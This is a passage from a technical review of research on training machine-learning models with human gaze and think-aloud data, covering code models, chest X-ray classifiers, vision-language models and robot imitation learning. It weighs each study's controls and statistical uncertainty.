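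## Gaze in training models to read text, code and images

It is easier to tell whether a trace has improved a classifier than whether it has improved a reward model, because researchers can check a classifier's answers against facts, such as whether a lung has collapsed. They have trained many classifiers with gaze data, and the benefit has depended on what the model had already learned and how they used the data in training.

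### Text

Gaze helped early language models with sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative), recognising names, and paraphrasing and shortening sentences, according to the survey *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading* (2026). Barrett and colleagues used gaze for sentiment analysis in 2018 with recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time. *GazBy* (2022) describes how Sood and colleagues used gaze for paraphrasing and shortening in 2020. Recurrent networks started with little knowledge of language, so even general facts about reading, such as which words people skip, could help them.

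Models such as BERT learn from a huge amount of text before they are trained on a particular task, which leaves less for gaze to add. *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) compared three such models with 12 readers. The readers judged the sentiment of 400 sentences from film reviews and looked for stated relations in 407 sentences from Wikipedia. The researchers averaged each word's total fixation time across readers, then checked whether the models ranked the words in the same order.

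Attention in a model's last layer hardly matched the readers' gaze. But a measure that follows attention through all the layers had a rank correlation with gaze of about 0.6 for the reviews and 0.4 to 0.6 for Wikipedia, where 1 would be a perfect match. Training BERT on the task didn't improve the match. For the reviews, each word's rarity in English matched the readers' gaze better than any of the language models did. Much of the information in averaged gaze is therefore available without an eye tracker. This may be one reason why individual readers' gaze helped more than averaged gaze in the grammar experiment by Bondar and colleagues.

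In the reviews, the correlation was much weaker for proper nouns (0.12) and for other nouns and verbs (0.16 each), so gaze might still add information for those words. Brandl and colleagues tested this by comparing several rankings of the words in each sentence by importance. They gave the words to a trained BERT one at a time, most important first, to see which ranking led it to the right answer soonest. For relations, the human ranking worked better than any of the three language models' rankings. For sentiment, it only equalled the ranking from a standard simulation of reading that ignores the task. Small networks trained from scratch on the task, without gaze data, gave the best rankings.

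### Code

Programmers reading code jump back to where a variable was defined or ahead to where a loop ends. The EyeTrans project (2024) recorded the eye movements of 27 programmers as they read and wrote Java, and built the gaze data into a specially designed transformer. *EyeMulator* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reused the recordings to train ordinary code models.

They matched each fixation to a piece of code and its grammatical class, such as a loop or a variable declaration. Each class then got a salience score, which estimates how likely a programmer is to look at a piece of code of that class. For loops, the counts were 7,876 hits and 4,876 misses, which gives a salience of 0.62. In training, each token's prediction error counts in proportion to

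weight = base + 1 / log(frequency + 2) + salience

The middle term gives rare tokens more weight and does not depend on gaze. With natural logarithms, it adds 0.51 for a token that appears five times and 0.14 for one that appears a thousand times. The method also generates artificial scanpaths from the programmers' most common jumps, and a DPO-style loss rewards the model for assigning higher probability to tokens on the path than to those off it. Nobody looked at the code in the training set, so the gaze data is synthetic and based largely on a table of averages.

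Zhang and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on three tasks, using either 200 examples or the full training set. Gaze weights improved the score in all 36 cases. The table shows averages over the six models.

| Task | 200 examples, no gaze | 200 examples, with gaze | Full set, no gaze | Full set, with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing code (% exactly right) | 74.1 | 87.2 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
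| Translating Java to C# (% exactly right) | 38.6 | 43.1 | 58.4 | 62.6 |
| Summarising code in English (METEOR, a text-overlap score) | 24.0 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 31.8 |

As the training data grew, the gains from gaze shrank only slightly for translation and summaries, and they increased for completion. They would be expected to shrink if gaze mainly made up for a lack of data. With the full dataset, four of the six models scored between 74% and 82% on completion without gaze and over 99% with it. This is a remarkably large effect for a table of how often programmers look at loops and declarations. Some of it may come from choosing among training runs. Zhang and colleagues report the best acceptable run from different settings and random seeds, which favours the gaze method unless the baseline had as many tries.

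The most useful control here used random weights. On code completion, the Llama model scored 81.9% without gaze weights, 84.4% with random weights and 85.1% with the full method. Random weights produced three quarters of the gain, and the remaining difference is about 10 of the 1,318 test examples.

Random weights did much worse with two other models, DeepSeek and StarCoder. On translation, for example, DeepSeek scored 52.4% with random weights and 65.7% with the full method. But these figures seem to come from a separate set of runs, since 65.7% is below the 66.9% that DeepSeek scored without gaze in the main results. Removing the salience term alone lowered scores almost as much as randomising all the weights. If each part of the method contributed separately, removing one should have lowered scores less, so the full runs may have differed in some other way.

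### Shortcuts in images

In images, gaze might do more than speed up learning, because it can show which of two features a label refers to. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays, half of which show a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so a tube is visible in 450 of those 500 and in only 25 of the others. A model that detects only the tube will be right 92.5% of the time. At a clinic that scans patients before treatment, nobody has a tube yet, so the same model will miss every collapsed lung. Predicting the training labels from a feature that happens to accompany the correct one is called *shortcut learning*.

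A radiologist checking for a collapsed lung looks mostly along the edge of the lung. If a developer blacks out everything the radiologist ignored, the chest tube used to treat the condition disappears from most training images, and the model can't learn from it. An auxiliary loss only discourages the model from attending to the tube, and how strongly it does so depends on the formula. Suppose 99% of the radiologist's gaze is on the lung edge and 1% on the tube, while the model divides its attention equally. The KL formula from *GazeAct*, which mainly penalises a model for missing what the person looked at, gives a penalty of 0.64. *Gaze-VLM* (Pani and Yang, 2025), which trains models to describe first-person video, swaps the two distributions, and this raises the penalty to 1.61. The swapped version is better suited to removing shortcuts, but it also penalises a model for using things that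 people notice without looking at them directly. Neither version helps if radiologists look at the tube too, perhaps to check its position.

To show that gaze has removed a shortcut, researchers need test images in which the shortcut fails. If they divide one hospital's X-rays at random into training and test sets, the tube predicts the disease in both, and a model that stops using it may score worse. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning*, describe a network trained to detect pneumonia that had learned to recognise a metal token in the corner of one hospital's scans and did much worse on scans from elsewhere.

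Their own experiment used a random split. They divided each image into 196 patches and gave most of the model only the 49 that radiologists had looked at most, adding the rest back before the last layer. The gaze data came from one radiologist for 410 mammograms and from three for 1,170 chest X-rays. On the mammograms, accuracy rose from 83.1% to 92.8%, or from 69 to 77 of the 83 test images. ResNet-50, an older type of network, got 76 right without gaze.

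Accuracy depended on the shape of the mask. When the 49 patches formed a single block around the most-viewed point, the model got 66 mammograms right, fewer than the 69 it got right with no mask. Masks based on the model's own attention also gave 69, so the successful gaze mask did more than hide most of the picture.

On the chest X-rays, accuracy rose from 81.2% to 85.6%, but the model got no better at ranking patients by risk. Its AUROC, the percentage chance that it scores a random diseased image higher than a random healthy one, stayed at about 74, compared with 50 for guessing.

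Ma and colleagues inspected heat maps of the model's attention and judged that they had clearly improved for 264 of the 410 mammograms. They offered this as evidence that gaze had corrected shortcuts. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the model would perform at another hospital.

Li, Xue and Su (2025), in *Gaze-Guided Learning*, make a similar claim about everyday photographs. Their baseline model had learned to associate people with the labels "bus" and "horse", because the photographs often included passengers or riders. Twenty people wearing a virtual-reality headset looked at software-enlarged versions of all 60,000 images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. With gaze data, a vision transformer's accuracy rose from 81.2% to 84.2%. Other networks gained between 0.7 and 10.8 percentage points, and the weakest one gained the most.

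This experiment also used a random split, so it doesn't show that the model stopped relying on people to recognise buses. The model takes gaze as an input, so somebody has to look at every new picture. That person could name the object instead, which would take less than the five seconds each image stayed on screen.

### Radiologists' gaze and other hospitals

*GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test on unfamiliar data. In an earlier study, five radiologists and three trainees had each read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times. For each session, Kittisut and colleagues blacked out whatever the reader hadn't looked at, and they trained seven types of image model on the results. They then trained a new final layer on complete images, so the finished models needed no gaze data. The models learned to grade lung disease from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe) and were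 tested on a separate collection of 2,897 X-rays.

Gaze from a single reader raised F1, a score that falls with both missed cases and false alarms, by an average of 1.9 points, which could be chance. Gaze from the three trainees together raised it by 5.9 points, and gaze from all eight readers by 7.5.

The researchers then tested the same models, without retraining, on two sets of X-rays from other institutions. On 6,054 studies from a COVID-19 competition, gaze from groups of readers raised AUROC by 1.9 to 4.2 points. On 1,938 X-rays from the MIMIC-Eye dataset, group gaze made no clear difference, and gaze from single readers lowered AUROC by 1.4 points. Gaze can therefore help on unfamiliar data, but not reliably. These tests didn't isolate a particular shortcut such as a tube, so it's unclear whether removing shortcuts caused the gains.

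The advantage of several readers also has two possible explanations. *GazeGNN* (2023) warns that each radiologist may have a personal search pattern, which makes it risky to use gaze only in training. Pooling readers should reduce that problem, but it also provides more training images, because each reading produces a different masked version of an X-ray. A single reader supplied about 700 masked images, and all eight together supplied 5,685. Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two effects. Adding the same number of randomly masked images would show how much of the gain came from variety alone.

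The type of model mattered even more than the number of readers. With gaze from all eight readers, convolutional networks, which process an image by combining small local patterns, gained 7.8 to 14.8 points in F1. Of the two transformers, one didn't change and the other, a standard vision transformer, got worse on all seven measures. Ma and colleagues had improved a vision transformer by masking, but their model got the masked patches back before its last layer.

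The readings took long enough that the same eight people could instead have graded up to 5,685 different X-rays, about twice as many as in the whole evaluation set. Gaze is most likely to be worth using when the recordings already exist, as they did here.

### Gaze maps or gaze statistics

Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2021), in *Observational Supervision for Medical Image Classification using Gaze Data*, hoped to collect gaze cheaply while doctors did their normal work. They described a radiologist's search with four statistics rather than by where the radiologist looked. These were the longest time on any one patch, the longest time on any small neighbourhood, the number of different patches visited, and the total time. Radiologists visited fewer patches when an image was abnormal, presumably because they stopped to examine what they had found.

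In one experiment, Saab and colleagues used a small labelled set to learn how gaze statistics differed between normal and abnormal images, then used those statistics to guess the labels of the remaining images. For chest X-rays, models trained on the guessed labels came within 5 AUROC points of models trained on real labels. For collapsed lungs, the models trained on guessed labels needed about twice as many images to perform equally well. They found more of the small abnormalities but missed more of the large ones, perhaps because radiologists spend longer on small ones.

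In another experiment, they kept the labels and added an auxiliary loss that made the model predict the gaze statistics from the image. They also tested two existing methods that use maps of where people looked. The table shows AUROC averaged over ten training runs.

| Training | Collapsed lung, chest X-ray | Any abnormality, chest X-ray | Brain metastasis, MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 81.5 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
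| Labels and gaze statistics | 83.0 | 84.3 | 80.8 |
| Labels and gaze maps, first method | 78.9 | 83.1 | 77.6 |
| Labels and gaze maps, second method | 78.3 | 82.9 | 65.3 |

Both map methods scored below labels alone on all three tasks, and one scored 13 points lower on the brain scans. The statistics improved scores on all three, but the gain clearly exceeded the uncertainty only for collapsed lungs, where the test set had 4,607 images.

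A likely reason for the difference is that radiologists spend much of their time searching. Most of their fixations on a healthy scan rule places out, so the map shows where they searched, and no region contains the evidence for "normal". A model that copies the map may learn to attend to places where there was nothing to find. The statistics still record how long and wide the search was, which is useful.

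Gaze maps may work better when the relevant place is always the same. *Follow My Eye* (2022) trained three types of network to grade knee X-rays, where the joint is the obvious place to look. Gaze maps improved all three and reduced overfitting. In one comparison, 100 gaze maps were enough to help a network trained on 400 images. But when Ma and colleagues applied the method to three sizes of network on their mammograms and chest X-rays, accuracy rose in three of the six cases and fell in the other three.

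### Models that combine images and language

In *Gaze-VLM*, Pani and Yang trained five vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, to describe what a person wearing a head-mounted camera was doing or would do in the next two seconds. They used about 33 hours of video from 80 wearers, with recordings of their gaze. A wearer's gaze often reaches an object before the hand does, so it can help predict what the person will do next. The researchers scored each description by how closely its meaning matched a reference caption. OpenAI's GPT-4V wrote the captions, so gaze supplemented machine-made labels rather than human ones.

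Training with gaze raised scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, by 9 to 10.5 points for future actions and by 5 to 7 points for current ones. After training, the models needed only ordinary video. Most of the benefit remained on cooking videos from a different dataset, where, without retraining, the gains were 5 to 9 points for future actions and 3 to 6 points for current ones.

Pani and Yang also checked whether their extra attention layers explained the gain. Adding similar layers without gaze raised one model's score for future actions from 65.3 to 67.0, while the gaze-trained version scored 75.1. In a smaller test, an evaluator checked descriptions without knowing which model had written them. The evaluator found invented objects or actions in 28 of 200 descriptions from the gaze-trained model and 41 of 200 from the baseline, a difference that could be due to chance.

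Whether gaze data helped or hurt depended on how Pani and Yang prepared it. A map built from one gaze point per frame scored 62.1, worse than using no gaze. Enlarging the spot around the point raised the score to 65.1, about level with the baseline. Combining the points from the previous 200 milliseconds gave 75.1. Pani and Yang explain that a single point may be recorded while the eye is jumping between fixations. That is plausible, but a typical fixation lasts about 200 milliseconds, so the combined map often covers little more than one fixation. A 13-point difference from such a small change is surprising and needs replication.

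They also applied the method to a benchmark with no recorded gaze, using gaze predicted by an existing model. The score for naming the next object a person would touch rose from 22.1 to 25.0. Because this gaze was synthetic, the gain must have come from something more general than the individual wearer's attention. The controls did not include shuffled gaze or a fixed spot in the centre of the picture, which would help to show how much of the main result has the same source.

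Hiding the regions people looked at is a simple test of whether a trained model uses them. When *ChartGaze* hid these regions from its gaze-trained model for answering questions about charts, accuracy fell from 67.9% to 59.9%, so the model did depend on them.

Other attempts to teach models human attention have made almost no difference. *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering* (2017) trained a model to answer questions about photographs while matching human-like attention maps generated by another model. Accuracy rose by 0.11 points in one version and 0.15 in another. *Learning what and where to attend* (2018) used maps in which people had marked the important parts of photographs. Training an ordinary ResNet-50 so that its internal activity matched these maps gave about the same accuracy as normal training. A network with a built-in attention module did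 better with the same maps, which suggests that a model needs a mechanism for selecting locations before it can use information about where to look.

Human attention maps also tend strongly towards the centre of the image. *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016) found that a fixed central blob had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the maps of people answering questions about pictures. In *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), which trained a vision-language model on radiologists' gaze, five radiologists each read 41 chest X-rays and looked longest at the four central squares of a 4-by-4 grid, where the heart and lungs are. A central blob would therefore reproduce part of their gaze too.

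## Gaze in training robots and game-playing agents

In imitation learning, a developer records people doing a task and trains a model to predict their actions from what the camera showed. The recording contains their actions but not what those actions depended on. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. If the camera can see the light, a model can fit the recordings by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, that model would never start to brake, because only braking turns the light on. More recordings from the same car would not help, since the light would be in all of them.

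Gaze might help because a driver who stops at a junction has usually looked at the traffic light or the pedestrians rather than the dashboard. Recording gaze also takes almost no extra time, since someone steering a robot has to watch the scene anyway.

### Atari games

*AGIL* (2018), an early example of this approach, trained one network to predict where a player would look, then a second to choose actions from two copies of the screen, one complete and one masked to leave mainly the area around the predicted gaze. The game paused at each step until the player acted, which kept the gaze and the picture synchronised. *Imitation Learning with Human Eye Gaze via Multi-Objective Prediction* (2021) points out that real-time tasks can't be paused like this. Its method trains a single network to predict the person's gaze and actions together.

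Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared these and other methods on 15 Atari games, using 1,160 minutes of new recordings. Their method, GABRIL, adds a loss that trains activity in the network's last image layer to match a map of where the player looked during, just before and just after each frame. They also made a misleading version of each game by adding a mark that showed the player's previous action. Players often repeat an action, so a model can predict many of the recorded actions by copying the mark. The table shows the average change in score compared with plain imitation.

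| Method | Uses gaze? | Ordinary games | Games with the misleading mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIL | Yes | +3.5% | +8.0% |
| Loss for ignoring places the player looked at | Yes | +1.4% | +0.8% |
| Predicting gaze and actions together | Yes | +5.2% | +12.8% |
| GABRIL | Yes | +13.0% | +27.1% |
| OREO, which hides random objects during training | No | +13.0% | +11.3% |
| OREO and GABRIL together | Yes | +21.9% | +29.3% |

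On ordinary games, OREO did as well as GABRIL without any gaze data. GABRIL did better when the images contained a shortcut. The loss that only penalises a model for ignoring places the player looked at hardly helped, perhaps because it doesn't discourage the model from also using the shortcut. GABRIL penalises activity in places the player ignored.

Even so, gaze only partly solved the problem. In 11 of the 15 games, GABRIL scored lower with the misleading mark than plain imitation did without it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also note that their method isn't designed to prevent shortcuts that rely on earlier time steps, such as copying the previous action because actions tend to repeat.

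### A crosshair on the robot's camera image

Many recent robot experiments start from a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers adapt it to a new task with demonstrations. Each demonstration pairs every frame with an action but usually has only one instruction for the whole task, so it has no label for which object matters at each moment.

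Zhou and colleagues drew a crosshair on images where the operator was looking and tested the idea on a two-armed robot. Operators in virtual-reality headsets recorded 200 demonstrations of each of six tasks, or 6.4 hours in total. The researchers adapted a VLA called π0 in three ways. One version used plain images, one added the KL attention loss from Pani and Yang, and one used images with the crosshair. Only the crosshair version received a gaze cue at deployment, and that cue was predicted. The table shows success rates over 50 attempts.

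| Task | Plain images | Attention loss | Gaze crosshair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls of the named colour | 38% | 60% | 72% |
| Stack cubes in order | 30% | 44% | 52% |
| Clear a table into two bins | 16% | 8% | 44% |
| Fold a towel | 42% | 20% | 44% |
| Put a toilet roll on a spindle | 18% | 44% | 72% |
| Catch a rolling ball | 14% | 24% | 52% |
| Average | 26.3% | 33.3% | 56.0% |

The crosshair's advantage over plain images was statistically significant on every task except towel folding. The crosshair also did better when one model learned all six tasks, with 49% success against 21% for plain images and 29% for the attention loss, and in the bowl task when the researchers removed the green backdrop used in the demonstrations (66% against 22% for plain images). However, they trained each model only once, so the results don't show how much success varies between training runs.

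The attention loss reduced success by 8 points on table clearing and 22 points on towel folding, the two longest tasks. The first drop is only four attempts and could easily be chance, but the second is eleven. One possible cause is that Zhou and colleagues kept the loss weight that Pani and Yang had used for synthetic gaze on other tasks. Success can depend heavily on this weight. When Pani and colleagues trained a robot with recorded gaze on six tasks, a weight of 0.001 raised average success from 59.5% to 73.5%, but 0.01 gave 58.0% and 10 gave 38.0%. A better-tuned attention loss might therefore have come closer to the crosshair's success rate.

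Zhou and colleagues tested how much the crosshair helped during deployment by removing it from the bowl-stacking model's images without retraining the model. Success fell from 72% to 58%, close to the 60% achieved with the attention loss. This suggests that the model kept some benefit from training with the crosshair but also benefited from seeing it during deployment. However, the drop is only seven attempts out of 50, and part of it may have occurred because the images no longer matched those used in training.

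#### What the crosshair adds when catching a ball

For the ball task, Zhou and colleagues trained separate models with crosshairs from different sources. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Position of the crosshair | Success rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted human gaze | 52% | 38.5–65.2% |
| Where the ball would be in about half a second, extrapolated from its motion | 38% | 25.9–51.8% |
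| Where the ball was | 12% | 5.6–23.8% |
| Random | 10% | 4.3–21.4% |
| No crosshair | 14% | 7.0–26.2% |

The random crosshair didn't help, so the gain didn't come just from drawing something on the image. Marking the ball's current position didn't help either, although that crosshair was on the ball in 94.5% of the 200 frames the researchers checked. Both cues that helped pointed ahead of the ball. Their intervals overlap widely, and the difference of seven catches in 50 could be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that gaze is better than simple extrapolation.

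A simpler explanation for why both crosshairs helped is that they gave the model information about motion that it otherwise lacked. The model's listed inputs are one image from each of three cameras and the robot's joint positions, apparently with no earlier frames, and one still image doesn't show which way a ball is rolling. The gaze predictor used three frames, and the extrapolation tracked the ball over time. Giving the plain model three frames would test how much of the gain came from motion information.

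People seem to look further ahead than the extrapolation could reliably reach. Operators' eyes settled near the interception point an average of 0.95 seconds before the arm moved, and the ball arrived 0.54 seconds after the arm moved. Extrapolating from when the eyes settled gave an average error of 420 pixels in an image 2,160 pixels wide, compared with 118 pixels when extrapolating from the arm's first movement. But the deployed robot received predicted gaze, and the predictions were less accurate on this task than on any other.

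Anticipation might explain the gains on tasks where the objects stay still until the robot moves them, since motion can't. In the table-clearing demonstrations, operators typically looked at the next object 1.7 seconds before gripping it, and at its destination 0.9 seconds before letting go. A crosshair can therefore mark the next step of a long task. Zhou and colleagues tested the random crosshair only on the ball task, so the other five tasks lack that control.

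#### Sharp vision only where a person would look

Predicted gaze can also reduce the computation a robot needs. In *Look, Focus, Act*, Chuang, Zou and colleagues (2025) imitated the human eye, which sees sharply only near the centre of its view. Their model divides the image into small patches near the predicted gaze point and larger ones further out. This takes 20 patches instead of 324 and cuts the image network's computation by 94%.

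Gaze had a modest effect on success. On six simulated tasks with pretrained image networks, the better of two gaze versions succeeded in 74% of attempts on average, against 70% with fine patches everywhere. With distracting objects in the scene, the figures were 51% and 45%. On a real robot, gaze did worse in three of four comparisons and better in one, but no difference exceeded four attempts out of 50. Chuang and colleagues did not test a sharp region chosen without human gaze, so the results are stronger evidence for focused vision than for using human gaze to direct it.

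### Recorded gaze against synthetic gaze

GazeAct, the dataset by Pani and colleagues, allows a more direct test of what recorded gaze adds. They trained a newer VLA, π0.5, with and without their attention loss and ran each version 100 times on each of 18 real tasks. Training with the loss raised average success from 48.1% to 58.6%, and success rose on every task.

Half of those attempts took place in altered scenes, with moved objects, new appearances or added distractors. Gaze raised success by 11.0 points in familiar scenes and 10.0 points in altered ones, so changing the scene lowered success by about as much as it did without gaze. If gaze mainly removed shortcuts, it should have helped more in the altered scenes.

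On six of the tasks, Pani and colleagues also replaced recorded gaze with other targets for the model's attention.

| Target for the model's attention | Average success |
|---|---|
| Recorded human gaze | 73.5% |
| Gaze predicted by an existing model | 67.2% |
| No target | 59.5% |
| The centre of the picture | 55.5% |
| All parts of the picture equally | 49.5% |

The two generic targets made the robot worse, so adding an attention loss was not enough to produce the benefit. Predicted gaze provided just over half of the gain from recorded gaze. The remaining difference of 6.3 points is the best evidence in robotics that recording people's gaze adds something a predictor misses. It may also reflect a poorly matched predictor, which was trained on first-person video rather than on these operators' gaze at the robot's camera images. A predictor trained on the operators' own gaze, like the one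 Zhou and colleagues used, could narrow the gap.

Transferring the recorded gaze between cameras failed for about 29% of targets in the right wrist camera and 21% in the left, so the model received a central target instead. Since central targets reduced success when used alone, better matching between cameras might increase the benefit of recorded gaze.

Pani and Yang used synthetic gaze from the same predictor in their earlier experiments. On LIBERO-Spatial, a simulated benchmark in which a robot picks up an object from ten different locations, synthetic gaze raised the success rate from 85.9% to 95.5%. Most of this gain came from two locations. Success rose from 50% to 100% when the object was next to a plate, and from 70.3% to 100% when it was on a wooden cabinet. Gaze reduced success in two other locations, from 100% to 91.3% and from 80% to 73.3%.

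Across four sets of LIBERO tasks, the average rose from 82.0% to 90.8%. Gains on three real-robot tasks were similar, at 8 to 12 points after full training.

Pani and colleagues also tried recorded gaze on LIBERO-Spatial, where the success rate rose from 57.9% to 69.6%. This 11.7-point gain is slightly larger than the 9.6-point gain from synthetic gaze, but the two can't be compared fairly because the experiments used different vision-language-action models. The model trained with recorded gaze scored well below the baseline in the synthetic-gaze experiment.

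### When gaze makes a robot worse

People controlling a robot may not look where they would if they were using their own hands. In *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?*, Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to move cutlery with their bare hands, a hand-held robot gripper, a robot arm that they moved directly, and a "leader-follower" system in which moving one arm controls another at a distance. With bare hands, people looked mainly at the object they were about to pick up or the place where it should go. With the leader-follower system, they looked much more at the gripper, probably because they couldn't feel where it was. Another eight people did the task with their own hands while wearing a headset, and they looked at their hands more when it showed the scene from above than when it showed their normal view.

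The researchers then tested the effect on training, on the task of putting a fork in a cup. All the robot's demonstrations came from the leader-follower system, but the gaze came from predictors trained on gaze from people using different devices. During training, the method kept the image clear around the predicted gaze point and blended the rest with a distracting pattern. The table shows successes out of 16 attempts.

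| Source of gaze | Picking up, familiar scene | Placing, familiar scene | Picking up, with distractors | Placing, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 7 | 15 | 3 | 6 |
| Bare hands | 12 | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| Hand-held gripper | 12 | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| Directly moved arm | 6 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Leader-follower system | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Gaze recorded while people worked with their bare hands helped in every column, especially with distractors. Gaze recorded with the leader-follower system did worse than no gaze in every column, even though it came from the same device as the demonstrations. Ishida and colleagues suggest that gaze at the gripper gives the robot little new information, because its joint sensors already report the gripper's position, and that gaze is harder to predict when it moves between several things. The training method probably made the result worse. If people looked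 at the gripper, the distracting pattern would often have covered the fork or the cup, teaching the robot to ignore what it needed to see.

This explanation fits the leader-follower results well but not the hand-held gripper results. People using that gripper didn't look at it significantly more than people using bare hands looked at their fingers, yet gaze data recorded with it reduced successful placements from 15 to 5. Each result comes from just 16 attempts at one task, so the order of the devices in the middle of the table is uncertain.

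Operators in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues and by Pani and colleagues also controlled robots remotely, and their gaze helped, probably because those methods left the whole image visible. A crosshair on the gripper covers only a few pixels, and a KL loss that favours the gripper still lets the model attend to the cup. Gaze that partly reflects controlling the device is therefore most harmful when a method hides the rest of the image.

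Telling people to look at the relevant objects made them look at those objects more with every device. This would be an easy remedy, but it increased their reported workload in the headset experiment, and Ishida and colleagues did not train robots on the resulting gaze.

### Attention maps without an eye tracker

Vision-language models can now produce similar attention maps without anyone recording gaze. *AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen2.5-VL to describe the task and list objects that might matter, based on sampled frames from each demonstration. Detection software found those objects in every frame. Qwen then selected the important ones, given the scene and the action the person had taken. For example, it could keep a pedestrian on the road and discard one on the pavement. Training penalised the robot's network for activity outside the selected regions.

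Gong and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with the demonstrations that Banayeeanzade and colleagues had collected, so they could compare it with methods that used the drivers' recorded gaze. The driving score rose from 47.8 with plain imitation to 62.4 on familiar routes, and from 12.2 to 30.2 on new routes. The best gaze method scored about 2 points lower in each case. That gap is smaller than the standard errors of the Qwen-based scores (3.9 and 2.8), so the result is best read as a tie, which is still strong for a method that needs no eye tracker.

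The comparison doesn't isolate the source of the maps, because the methods also used them differently. Processing made a large difference. When Gong and colleagues built each map from a single frame instead of blending in recent ones, the score on familiar routes fell from 62.4 to 49.8, barely above plain imitation. A more informative test would train one network with gaze maps and another with Qwen's maps, using the same loss. On a real robot arm, the Qwen-based method succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts and plain imitation in 8, but that test included no gaze method.

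Demonstrated actions contain more information about which parts of an image matter than plain imitation extracts. In *Attention from Action, for Action*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a module called Seeker to choose image regions that help predict the person's next action. Seeker uses neither gaze nor marked regions, although it relies on a large pretrained image network. A robot model then receives a close-up of the chosen region. With 100 demonstrations for each of six simulated tasks, this method averaged 62.6% success, compared with 42.6% for the best comparable method. Regions chosen with privileged knowledge of the task gave 64.2%, so gaze had little room to improve on Seeker in these tasks. Seeker's advantage over a strong full-image model persisted with 1,000 demonstrations per task.

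People can also mark what matters directly. In *GuidedAttention* (Murooka, Nakajo and colleagues, 2026), a person clicked two important points in the first frame of each demonstration, such as the end of a cable and the base of a pole. Software tracked any moving points through the remaining frames. Clicks take a little extra work but are much less ambiguous than glances. Across three simulated tasks, training a robot to predict these points raised its success rate from 67.8% to 83.3%. If the robot chose the wrong points in an unfamiliar scene, a person could correct them with another click before it started.

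Murooka and colleagues also compared their method with drawing the points on the image. On a simulated task of placing a ring over a pole, the predicted points gave 87% success, compared with 50% to 60% for drawn markers. Zhou and colleagues found the reverse, with the drawn crosshair doing better than the attention loss. The models, tasks and cues all differed, so neither result shows that one way of using attention is generally better.

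Human gaze is most likely to add useful information when neither the actions nor general knowledge reveals what matters. Seeker selects whatever predicts the action, and in the braking example the dashboard light predicts it perfectly. A vision-language model could reject the light using general knowledge of driving, but its knowledge may not include the faint cues that an experienced surgeon or machinist relies on. The robot tasks tested so far mostly involve bowls, cups and towels, whose relevance a general model can easily infer. A better test of human gaze would use specialist tasks and compare recorded gaze, a gaze predictor trained on the same people, and a vision-language model's maps under the same training loss.

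## Think-aloud reports and written rationales

A few spoken words could reveal what an annotator thought of a phrase, while gaze can show only that they stopped at it. Speech is also the trace that most resembles what language models already learn from, since a transcript of someone solving a problem is much like the reasoning a model writes before its answer. But speech helps only if what people say is related to how they decide.

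### When speech tracks thought

In a think-aloud study, people voice whatever comes to mind while they work on a problem, and researchers analyse the transcripts. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) raised the main doubt about such evidence, arguing that people often can't observe the causes of their own judgements and fill the gap with plausible reasons. In one of their experiments, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They strongly favoured the rightmost pair, yet nobody gave its position as a reason.

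Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the value of a report depends on when people give it and what they have to report. Someone who mutters "eight over eight is one" while working on a problem is voicing information already in short-term memory, which takes little extra processing. If asked an hour later why they started with the eights, they must remember or infer the reason, and may invent one. Even reports given during the task are incomplete, because people carry out well-practised steps without putting them into words.

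The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the shoppers were explaining a choice they had already made. A rationale is therefore more open to invention than a think-aloud report. It can still be useful for training. If an annotator writes that a response gets a date wrong, a developer can use that fact whether or not the error decided the verdict.

Another worry is that speaking changes how people think. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, cite a meta-analysis of 94 studies that found no evidence of this. They also tested it themselves with the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. They asked 640 people to think aloud and had 60 others play without that instruction. On the same problems, the think-aloud group solved 49% and the other group 53%, a difference that could be due to chance.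 Thinking aloud made people about 6% slower (125 seconds per problem against 118). The same problems were hard for both groups, so speaking didn't seem to change how people approached them. With only 60 people in the comparison group, a small effect on accuracy remains possible.

Getting people to talk was harder. Software prompted anyone who fell quiet, but the researchers still discarded 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings because they contained nothing relevant. Other exclusions left 4,947, which cost about 90 cents each in participant payments. Analysis used to cost more than collecting the recordings. A human coder needed more than eight hours to turn 50 transcripts into diagrams of the steps each player tried, so the full set would have taken over 800 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded all of them in under two hours for $74, although it agreed with the human coders somewhat less than they agreed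 with each other.

Players succeeded in 20% of attempts at problems that require division, compared with 59% of attempts at the rest. The transcripts show that 47% of those who failed the division problems never tried dividing. An outcome label would not distinguish them from players who divided but made a slip.

### What speech adds to a choice

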